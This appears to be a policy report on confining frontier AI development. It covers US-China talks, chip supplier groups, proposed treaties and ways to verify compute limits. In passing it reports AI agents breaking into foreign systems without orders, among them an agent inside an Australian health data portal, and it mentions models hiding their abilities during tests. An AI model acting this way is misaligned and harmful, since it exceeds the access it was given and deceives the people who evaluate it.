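An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's capacity for large training runs and require only two governments to agree. Oye's argument that small groups identify common interests more easily applies particularly well to accidents, because if an AI agent enters a government's systems, that government may be the one that most needs an explanation.

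The Straits Times reports an example that researcher Christopher LaRoche gives in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering it, it is unclear how the American government would convince China that the attack was not deliberate. A quick explanation could help, and the government would have little need to consult a third state first.

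*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, argues that cooperation between the two countries requires self-interest but not trust. It reasons that an out-of-control AI system could cause enough chaos to threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese developers, so it may worry more about an American company releasing a model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. That would give it a selfish reason to learn how the US government handles that risk. This is a guess about the party's thinking, though it fits Xi's repeated calls for human control.

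On the American side, the think tank sees an opening because the Trump administration has changed course. After opposing regulation, the administration created what the think tank calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It also used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. A government that already restrains its own developers has more to offer in a negotiation.

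Before the September talks, the think tank proposed five results:

1. a direct line for urgent AI safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition;
3. a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to slow risky development;
4. a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under human control;
5. a statement by both presidents about the danger of losing control.

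The governments have agreed to the first in principle, and their regular dialogue could become the third. They have not announced the definition, the research commitment or a joint statement on loss of control. The definition would probably help most, because negotiators need one before they can decide which capabilities to limit. Chinese state television also asked for a definition in late August, in a post widely read as setting out China's conditions for the talks.

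The United States and China can also influence other states. Li, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, expects that if the two countries balanced development and safety, they would serve as a model for others. Governments without their own frontier developers might well adopt testing rules that both American and Chinese companies already followed. But a good example does not stop a state that wants to catch up, and the two countries have more power over such a state through their chip sales.

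The record only partly supports the claim that two governments can move quickly. Trump and Xi met three times in just over six months and agreed on the channel at their second meeting. But three years after Biden and Xi first agreed to talk about AI, the channel still had no public rules, and a change of president had already ended one round of talks.

### Reasons to expect little from a bilateral agreement

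Few analysts who follow the talks expect them to produce arms control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society expects a looser set of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, which would take at least one to two years to develop. VOA reports that McGuire, whose work on chips supports strict export controls, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks.

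Distrust is the most obvious obstacle. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Li describes the same problem from the Chinese side. Each country fears losing its position in computing, military AI and industrial standards, so neither will pause alone. As calls to slow down have grown louder, development has only sped up.

Li calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Bessent's words would also fit the more hopeful trust dilemma of *The Manhattan Trap*, because refusing to stop alone is reasonable in both cases. The two governments' willingness to accept a joint pause they could verify would better show which dilemma they face, but neither has publicly said it would accept one. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's calculation.

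Trump has given some reason to think that it would not. At his press conference on 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor at a Beijing university, thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Chan thinks that confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to hold talks. Both could be right, because a government that feels safely ahead can exchange information at little risk but has little reason to accept a limit that would let its rival catch up.

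The Chinese government objects to the controls that help preserve this lead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the chip rule that the US government announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Li argues that responsible countries should not use core technologies to put pressure on others or stretch the idea of national security to block AI supply chains. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

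The dispute over chips goes beyond one rule, because long confinement would require China to withhold its own chips from outsiders and so help run the kind of restriction it now condemns. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The Chinese government could change its position if it came to fear the spread of some capability, as the Soviet government did with nuclear weapons, but it would have to explain the change to the many countries it has promised to help develop AI.

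Even when both leaders want an agreement, their governments may struggle to carry it out. Asia Society describes a gap between the officials who understand frontier models and those who have the power to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing these models, but it can't stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury leads the talks with China, although it has a small staff for the task and AI is not among its traditional responsibilities.

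Responsibility for AI is just as divided in China. The internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military all have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of a frontier model. An American expert who discovered a dangerous capability might therefore have no Chinese counterpart who could both understand a warning and act on it. Asia Society partly blames this kind of weakness for the failure of the Geneva talks, which diplomats and White House staff ran without institutions that could test models or enforce a decision.

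The American cabinet is also divided over what to offer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Chinese negotiators can't be sure which policy will be in force in a year, so any American promise about chips is worth less to them.

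States outside the talks may resent rules they had no part in writing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance of AI poses an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. The next day Trump told the same gathering that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Carney did not object to talks between the two largest powers, and many states would probably welcome fewer accidents. They would have more reason to resent an agreement that limited what others could build but left the two powers free to build it themselves. Such resentment can last a long time, as it has in disputes over the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

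### Terms that two states can keep whatever others do

Most of these objections apply much more strongly to a limit on AI development than to an exchange of warnings. The possible terms also differ in how easily an outsider could undo them. The times in the table assume that the United States and China keep their promises to each other.

| Possible term | What an outsider could do | How long two states could keep it alone |
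|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Cause an incident that neither party knows about | Indefinitely |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Automate its own weapons | Indefinitely |
| Exchange of testing methods | Release models without testing them | Indefinitely |
| Published research on controlling AI | Use it without contributing | Indefinitely |
| Ban on publishing dangerous models | Publish one of its own | Until an outsider can train or steal one |
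| Slower growth of training runs | Narrow the gap | Possibly several years |
| Cap or pause on training | Reach the same capability | About one to two years on the earlier estimates |

To set up a system of incident notices, both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to handle the reports. The controls that American companies promised in December could provide some of this information, because they are meant to detect models that access computer systems in unexpected ways.

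The threshold would determine how often the channel was used. Triolo suggests a notice whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each could reveal a weakness in a company's security. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants incidents that affect nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. A simple arrangement based on this division could have technical staff handle most reports and send the few that might start a war to the leaders over a direct line.

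The channel would be useful even if an outsider caused the incident, because each government could tell the other that it was not responsible. But it would protect only the two parties. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health data portals, and a purely bilateral system would not require the US government to warn Australia. Notifying other states as well would fix this without weakening the original promise.

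The United States and China can also keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons whatever other countries do, because each government decides how it launches its own. If Russia automated its launch decisions, American commanders might feel pressure to respond faster, but they would still have good reason to keep a person in charge, since a false alarm could kill millions. A promise about all military decisions would be harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A person with five seconds to approve a strike would satisfy a loosely worded rule but have little control, so the rule would have to specify which decisions it covers and how much time and information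 the person needs.

Testing practice is the third area where two states could act alone. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri thinks the talks should next cover developers' duties before release, because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. Neither country would lose much by testing while others did not. The American order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release, which is short compared with the 14 months that, by the earlier estimate, the best-equipped outsider would need to catch up.

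Secrecy limits how much the two governments could share. The American tests for dangerous cyber skills are classified, because knowing when officials consider a model dangerous could reveal what US cyber forces can do. Asia Society suggests biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants third parties to have those weapons. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and China's safety framework lists the same kinds of misuse. Officials could begin by comparing which tasks they test and how they prevent a model from hiding its abilities, without exchanging the dangerous answers.

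Research on controlling AI may be worth publishing even if the other country publishes nothing. The Center for American Progress argues that better safety methods in Chinese models would also protect Americans, particularly when Chinese companies release those models publicly. The argument is persuasive for methods that only make a model safer. But some research on control also makes models more useful, and a government worried about losing its lead would want to review that work before publication.

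### Terms that outsiders can undo

Outsiders could more easily undermine a ban on publishing dangerous models. In August, Bessent reportedly raised the idea of guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The two governments are well placed to begin such a ban, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The ban would stop working once a developer elsewhere could train and publish a comparable model. It would also require the Chinese government to restrict a business that it promotes abroad as evidence of China's openness.

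Slowing development would be safer for the two countries than stopping it, because outsiders would be chasing a moving target. This is roughly what more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies supported when they called for governments to help "pace the frontier", although their letter did not define how. Suppose that the two let their largest training runs grow by half each year. An outsider whose compute doubled yearly, and whose methods were as good, would close the earlier 8.3-fold gap in:

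ln(8.3) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 7.4 years

The outsider would need that long only to match the size of their training runs, and it would reach any fixed level of capability much sooner. A slower pace also leaves the two countries less time for safety research than a full stop would, because their own models continue to improve.

A cap or pause on training would depend on other states more than any other term of an agreement. It would also require the two governments to trust each other on the subject where they trust each other least. While they bring in the supplier states that a cap would need, they could run the incident channel and compare their tests. This would show whether their officials can work together before either government gives up anything it wants to keep.

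## What supplier groups and global treaties add

An agreement between the United States and China would leave other states free to buy more chips and to train models on the chips they already have. An agreement among a small group of supplier states could stop most of those purchases, but limiting training on existing chips would take a wider treaty that the other states accept. As of early December 2026, neither agreement exists. The American-led Pax Silica declaration brings together many of the states that make chips, but its purpose is to help them build more AI. The United Nations has bodies that study and discuss AI but none that limits it.

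| Form | Who joins | What members give up | What they get | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier group | States that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Sales to outsiders | Assurance that competitors won't take those sales | New chips for outsiders |
| Chip agreement with conditions | The suppliers, and states that want to keep buying | Freedom to host large training runs without rules | Advanced chips | Unregulated data centres in third countries |
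| Global treaty with limits | As many states as possible | Large training runs and some research | Protection from other states' runs | Chips already abroad, and better methods for using them |
| Global forum | Nearly all states | Very little | Information and a hearing | None directly |

### Why four supplier states matter so much

France has Mistral and India has a large public stock of chips, but if either joined an agreement, it would mainly restrain itself. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can restrain other states by refusing to sell to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) compares them with nuclear suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

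How much a state can do alone depends on whether companies elsewhere sell the same product. The Netherlands can block sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by itself because ASML has no competitor. To withhold memory chips, South Korea needs the United States to restrict Micron, and to withhold chip fabrication, Taiwan needs South Korea to restrict Samsung. If only one state in each pair refuses, the other state's companies get the business, so supplier states need common rules.

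The four countries also matter at different times. Refusing to sell finished chips hurts an outsider within months, but refusing to sell lithography machines takes years to have its full effect, because a new factory would have needed years to produce chips anyway. A one-year agreement therefore depends most on Taiwan and South Korea, while a ten-year one depends just as much on the Netherlands and Japan.

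By the earlier estimates, cutting off new chips delays the best-equipped outsider by less than a year, but delays one with only 2,000 H100s by more than two years. A supplier group therefore slows the best-equipped outsider least, even though its members have most reason to worry about that state.

The suppliers' companies would lose sales because of this delay. With a shared list, each company can at least be confident that its competitors are turning away the same customers. Without that confidence, commercial rivalry could split the group, as it split the nuclear suppliers.

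### Pax Silica's members and commitments

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, 24 countries, including the United States, have signed its declaration. Taiwan takes part without signing, and its representative office in the United States endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with its American counterpart. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, also counts the European Union as a participant and notes that the group has been criticized for the absence of Canada and Mexico.

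The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists shared beliefs and intentions. Its signatories want reliable supply chains, private investment and fair competition, and they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration comes closest to an export control when it mentions "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" for sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each government keeps the policy it already had. The declaration has no list of restricted goods, no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties.

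Later texts favour growth more strongly. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called innovation and investment "the surest path to broad-based prosperity" (The National, 2026).

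Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration prompted the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint about closed circles. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security. The signatories also call the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign.

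Membership doesn't guarantee chips either. The day after Singapore signed in San Francisco, the US government announced that exporters would need a licence to send it advanced chips. The Emirates gained easier access in July, but the Commerce Department cited their wartime support and their trade as the reasons. A supplier group built for confinement would make access depend on how a member handles chips. At present, Washington decides each case by its own criteria, so a government that joins can't know what it will receive.

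Bean finds few tangible results so far, including a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project in Panama to track high-value cargo. The Panama project is more relevant to confinement because Bean expects real-time tracking could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. If the tracking works, a later supplier group could use the same system.

### Whether a supplier group could include China

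Pax Silica excludes China. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China on AI supply chains. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented it as part of winning the AI race and accused opponents of turning supply chains into "tools of political coercion".

During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports to communist countries, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start. Pax Silica resembles CoCom, but an agreement that treats China as a partner in confining AI would need something closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

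A supplier group could work without China only until about 2030, when Huawei may have surplus chips to export. The best time to ask China to promise not to export them is before then, while it would give up little by agreeing.

China would probably want something in return, most obviously an end to the controls on China itself. The US government would find that hard to accept while it wants to stay ahead. Taiwan is another difficulty, since China would not participate if Taiwan did so as a state.

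The two governments could avoid both problems by making parallel promises. In its agreement with the United States, China would promise not to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. The allied suppliers would adopt the same ban among themselves. Nobody would have to join a common organisation, and the controls on China could stay in place while the two sides argued about them. Each side would still need some way to check the other's exports, and China might refuse to help enforce export controls on outsiders while it remained under American ones.

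### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes using export controls to reward states for regulating AI. The proposal copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety rules for the largest training runs and check that states enforced them. Only states that complied could buy advanced chips in large quantities, but others could start buying once they met the conditions.

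The agreement needs the active support of only five states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would build it up in four phases:

1. give every advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies;
2. keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and audit the holders at random;
3. require security features in the chips themselves, such as location checks or limits on linking them together;
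4. withhold chips from states that stay out.

The features in the third phase would let suppliers treat buyers differently. They could sell a state chips that can run models but can't be linked into a cluster large enough for frontier training.

Belfield's main target is the "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no rules, much as a tax haven attracts money. The United States and China could each forbid their own companies to train models there, but without control over the chips, they could do little about a local developer or a company from a fourth country.

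The proposal rests partly on the claim that states can't usefully stockpile chips, because each new generation soon makes the last one obsolete. Old chips would not keep a state at a moving frontier, but a state could still use chips it bought before the agreement began to cross a fixed limit years later.

Belfield also assumed that nobody else would sell to the havens. In September 2024 the paper described smuggling as "relatively small and insignificant", a judgement that Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025 has since undermined. The paper also described a Chinese supply chain as years if not decades from independence. That judgement has held up better, but China could have chips to export within about four years. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage.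 China, the most likely alternative seller, would then be free to supply every state that the agreement turned away.

The idea would work better alongside a bilateral agreement in which China promised not to undercut it. Even then, Belfield expects complaints that it divides states into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might resent losing access until they had passed suitable laws.

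### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop frontier development in the member states as well. Besides the limits on training runs and the council led by the United States and China, which earlier sections describe, the main terms are these:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Models from before the agreement | People may keep using them, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP |
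| Existing chips | Within 120 days, members move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites |
| New chips | Only monitored factories may produce them |
| Research | Members ban or supervise work on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips |
| Trade with outsiders | Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines |
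| An outsider that goes ahead | Members begin with sanctions and similar pressure, and may resort to sabotage or military strikes on its AI hardware |
| Withdrawal | A member gives a year's notice, and surrenders or disables its large clusters and chipmaking machines |

Unlike a supplier group, these terms can cover the chips already in other countries and the research that makes those chips more useful. In return, ordinary members could keep using supervised chips and existing models. Taiwan could follow the agreement without being a party to it. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

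Ordinary members would have little say. The executive council decides by consensus, and each government on it can veto the technical staff. Other members may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But an amendment takes effect once the council agrees, so a parliament that approved the treaty would accept future limits without voting on them.

The arrangement also depends on two rivals continuing to agree. The whole council must consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The head of the technical staff can tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days if either government objects. Scher and colleagues accept these vetoes because they doubt that either power would join without them.

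Their most demanding assumption is that members can stop research. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay outside monitored sites, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods continued to improve threefold a year, then after three years the same run would achieve what now takes:

10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small group could produce a model of that size or better on machines that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think a ban on research is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. But they concede that a few researchers using a different approach and ordinary computers might escape notice.

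They also expect that the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through their influence and access to AI infrastructure, but admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist even in the two leading countries. Attracting other states would require their governments to share the fear of superintelligence, and the 35 governments that endorsed growth over strict regulation in June were moving away from that view.

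### What the existing global bodies can require

| Body | Who takes part | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
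| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | States that choose to join | Only what members accept in its charter |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to civilian AI. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy. The dialogue lets governments meet each year to compare their approaches, with the first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could still help with confinement indirectly. A small state with no experts of its own, deciding whether to accept a limit on AI, may trust an international summary of the evidence more than an American or Chinese one.

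The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to adopt laws or other measures to carry it out. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to apply the terms. The convention also leaves out national defence, allows exceptions for national security, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, so a state could comply fully and still host the largest training run in the world.

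China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. The proposal aims to share the benefits of AI, align technical standards and help developing countries build their own capacity. It sets no limit on training, and if it succeeds, it might even increase the number of states able to train AI systems. It could help confinement if China offered AI assistance to states that accepted a limit, as the nuclear powers offered reactors.

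Only the UN Security Council can bind nearly every state at once. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to report large computing clusters or prevent dangerous training runs. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution, so the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, would have to agree first. Russia would also gain a say despite its small AI industry.

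### What other states say they want

Governments outside the two leading countries mostly ask for access, investment and influence. Varghese reports in *Major move* that the Emirates joined Pax Silica while trying to secure some of the most advanced American chips. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines used his annual address in July 2026 to promote a planned industrial zone linked to the initiative. Indonesia, which has large supplies of nickel and silica sand, has not signed, but Mondaq reports that the country appears to have separate arrangements with American organisations.

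Others worry about dependence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussing India's reasons for joining Pax Silica, notes that some commentators describe it as a "club" whose members could cut off outsiders' semiconductor supplies. French President Emmanuel Macron wants more AI development within the European Union. Bean finds in the AI Impact Summit's declaration that many developing countries want training in programming and engineering. Canada's prime minister has called for global rules without proposing a ceiling on AI training.

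These requests make bargaining possible because the leading states control much of what the others want. But giving them chips would defeat the purpose of confining AI development. The 18,000 chips planned for the first phase of Saudi Arabia's Humain project have about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s and could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 140 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Offering access to finished models, or to monitored chips in another country, would be safer, but it would not satisfy governments that want AI they can control themselves, such as France's.

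### Whether to include every state

The practical argument for including every state is that developers could move to any state the limit doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues consider a superintelligence built by one state outside the treaty comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so in their view a treaty with 190 members can still fail because of the few states that haven't joined. A government that is less worried can tolerate more non-members, since a state that can't come near the threshold is of no use to developers trying to avoid the limit.

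Fairness is a separate argument for a treaty open to all countries. Australia had an American company's AI agent in its health data portal but had played no part in making the rules for that company. An open treaty would give such countries a say, and a country that had helped write a limit would have less reason to see the limit as a way to keep it behind. This matters most for states whose cooperation the founders will need later.

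In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against any binding agreement of this kind. They think the United States leads in AI, that a limit would let others catch up, and that authoritarian governments would sign and then cheat. They add that countries can't agree on what "safe" AI means, and that inspectors would need deep access to models and code, which companies and governments would refuse. They note that China declined to sign even a nonbinding text on military AI.

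The objection about definitions is right for broad treaties on safe or fair AI, and it helps explain why the existing ones require so little. It has less force against a limit set in FLOP, which negotiators can agree on without sharing any values. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar numerical limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The risk of cheating is a stronger objection, but it also applies to two-party agreements, and it is a reason to reject terms that nobody can check.

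Losing the American lead is a drawback, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their draft. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how long the lead would otherwise last. McBride and Thierer observe that the cost of training advanced models, which still excludes many countries, is changing rapidly. If so, even a lasting lead would not keep today's dangerous capabilities away from other states. They also made their low estimate of the danger in January 2025, before AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

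The American government opposes global AI governance. A White House adviser "totally" rejects it, according to a New India Abroad headline, and Trump said much the same in Shenzhen in November. A universal treaty with strong terms is therefore out of reach for now, and one without the United States would leave most of the world's AI computing power uncovered.

Slow negotiation would be a problem even with American support. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its inspection model. At the rate AI methods improve, a limit that looked strict when talks began could be useless long before thirteen years had passed.

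An agreement that started with the United States, China and the suppliers would avoid this delay, but countries that joined later would have to accept a text they did not write. Seats on the body that revises the limits would give them some influence over later changes, and the founders would give up less by offering seats than by handing out chips.

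## How to verify an agreement with two parties or with many

Inspectors with access to a data centre can already count its chips, and satellites can find most large data centres without anyone's permission. Proving what the chips are computing is harder, and no known method reliably finds a site with only a few hundred chips. Two rivals could therefore check a high limit on training compute with inspections, cameras and their own intelligence agencies. A low limit would bring thousands of small sites in many countries under the agreement, and checking them would almost certainly take an international agency.

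In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, checking that chips at known sites are used within the rules, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as training comes to need less compute.

### Registering chips and auditing production

The first step is a register in which each government declares its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that governments could start this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

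Production audits would keep the register up to date. Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared site. Few companies make the memory for these chips or do the advanced packaging, so inspectors would have few plants to cover. They could also compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of memory stacks, since every chip of a given type needs the same number of stacks. China's factories would need the same audits as TSMC's.

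Later checks show whether the chips are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives high ratings to on-site inspections and to a new idea, asking buyers at short notice to send back particular chips. Video inspections get a medium rating, but they intrude less. Random samples keep the work manageable. Suppose that 5% of a site's registered chips are missing. If inspectors ask for 60 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

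1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But chips also break, and owners make mistakes in their records. If an honest owner has scrapped 1% of its chips without reporting it, the same test finds a gap 45% of the time. Inspectors would therefore have to consider how many chips are missing, which is typically about three in the first case and none or one in the second.

Future chips could report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. That can distinguish Norway from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think chips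 probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this.

Supplier states can try these methods before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export controls as a test, since these states already need to know where the chips they sell end up.

### Checking what large sites are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records what its chips did, inspectors check enough of the records to trust them, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

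The lower the limit, the fewer chip-hours inspectors can leave unchecked. China's estimated 3.5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could leave almost half of that unchecked and still rule out a violation in those 90 days. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for all but about one chip-hour in 11,000.

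One way to check the records is to repeat some of the declared work on other machines and compare the results. Those machines have to be in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside by measuring how much power the chips draw. This exposes less of the work, but a state could cheat by changing the pattern of power use, and a permitted job could look like a forbidden one.

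Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. In one design, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves, but the group has only a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that many groups would need to train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and equipment but would not need to see any code.

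Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the operator declared, and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the other technical methods in their survey also need years of development. Until these methods are ready, closer physical access can often replace them.

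*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection ready for use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Permanent inspectors, which the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978, would partly solve the monitoring problem. If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and verify that they stay off. This is reliable but expensive, so the agreement would need to specify who bears the loss.

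### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Other buildings of that size rarely have large cooling towers. The table shows how quickly cooling equipment stops being a useful sign as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | What the site resembles |
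|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary cooling units | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Millions of small commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt figure on one public analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images. The program found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if a state hides it.

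Electricity records can narrow the search because data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. If a method wrongly flagged 5% of the buildings it examined, inspectors could check the 50 false alarms among 1,000 large power users, but not the 50,000 among a million small ones.

Sales records give a rough ceiling on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and they think further work would leave about a million unexplained. If each of those performed like an H100 and one state secretly held them all, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is below the higher limit but 3,000 times the lower one.

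The search also gets harder as training methods improve. Training a model to match Grok 4 in 90 days took about 160,000 H100s in July 2025. It would take only 10,000 by early 2028 if methods improve threefold a year, or by early 2027 if they improve sixfold. A developer could then train such a model at a site that may not be recognisable in satellite images. Tracking every new chip from the factory would still help, because inspectors would need to find only the chips made before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

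People who work at a secret site may be easier to find than the site itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work probably the most effective ways to detect secret projects. An agreement could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors question staff. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so a report should lead to an inspection before anyone alleges a violation.

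### Why limits on research are harder to check

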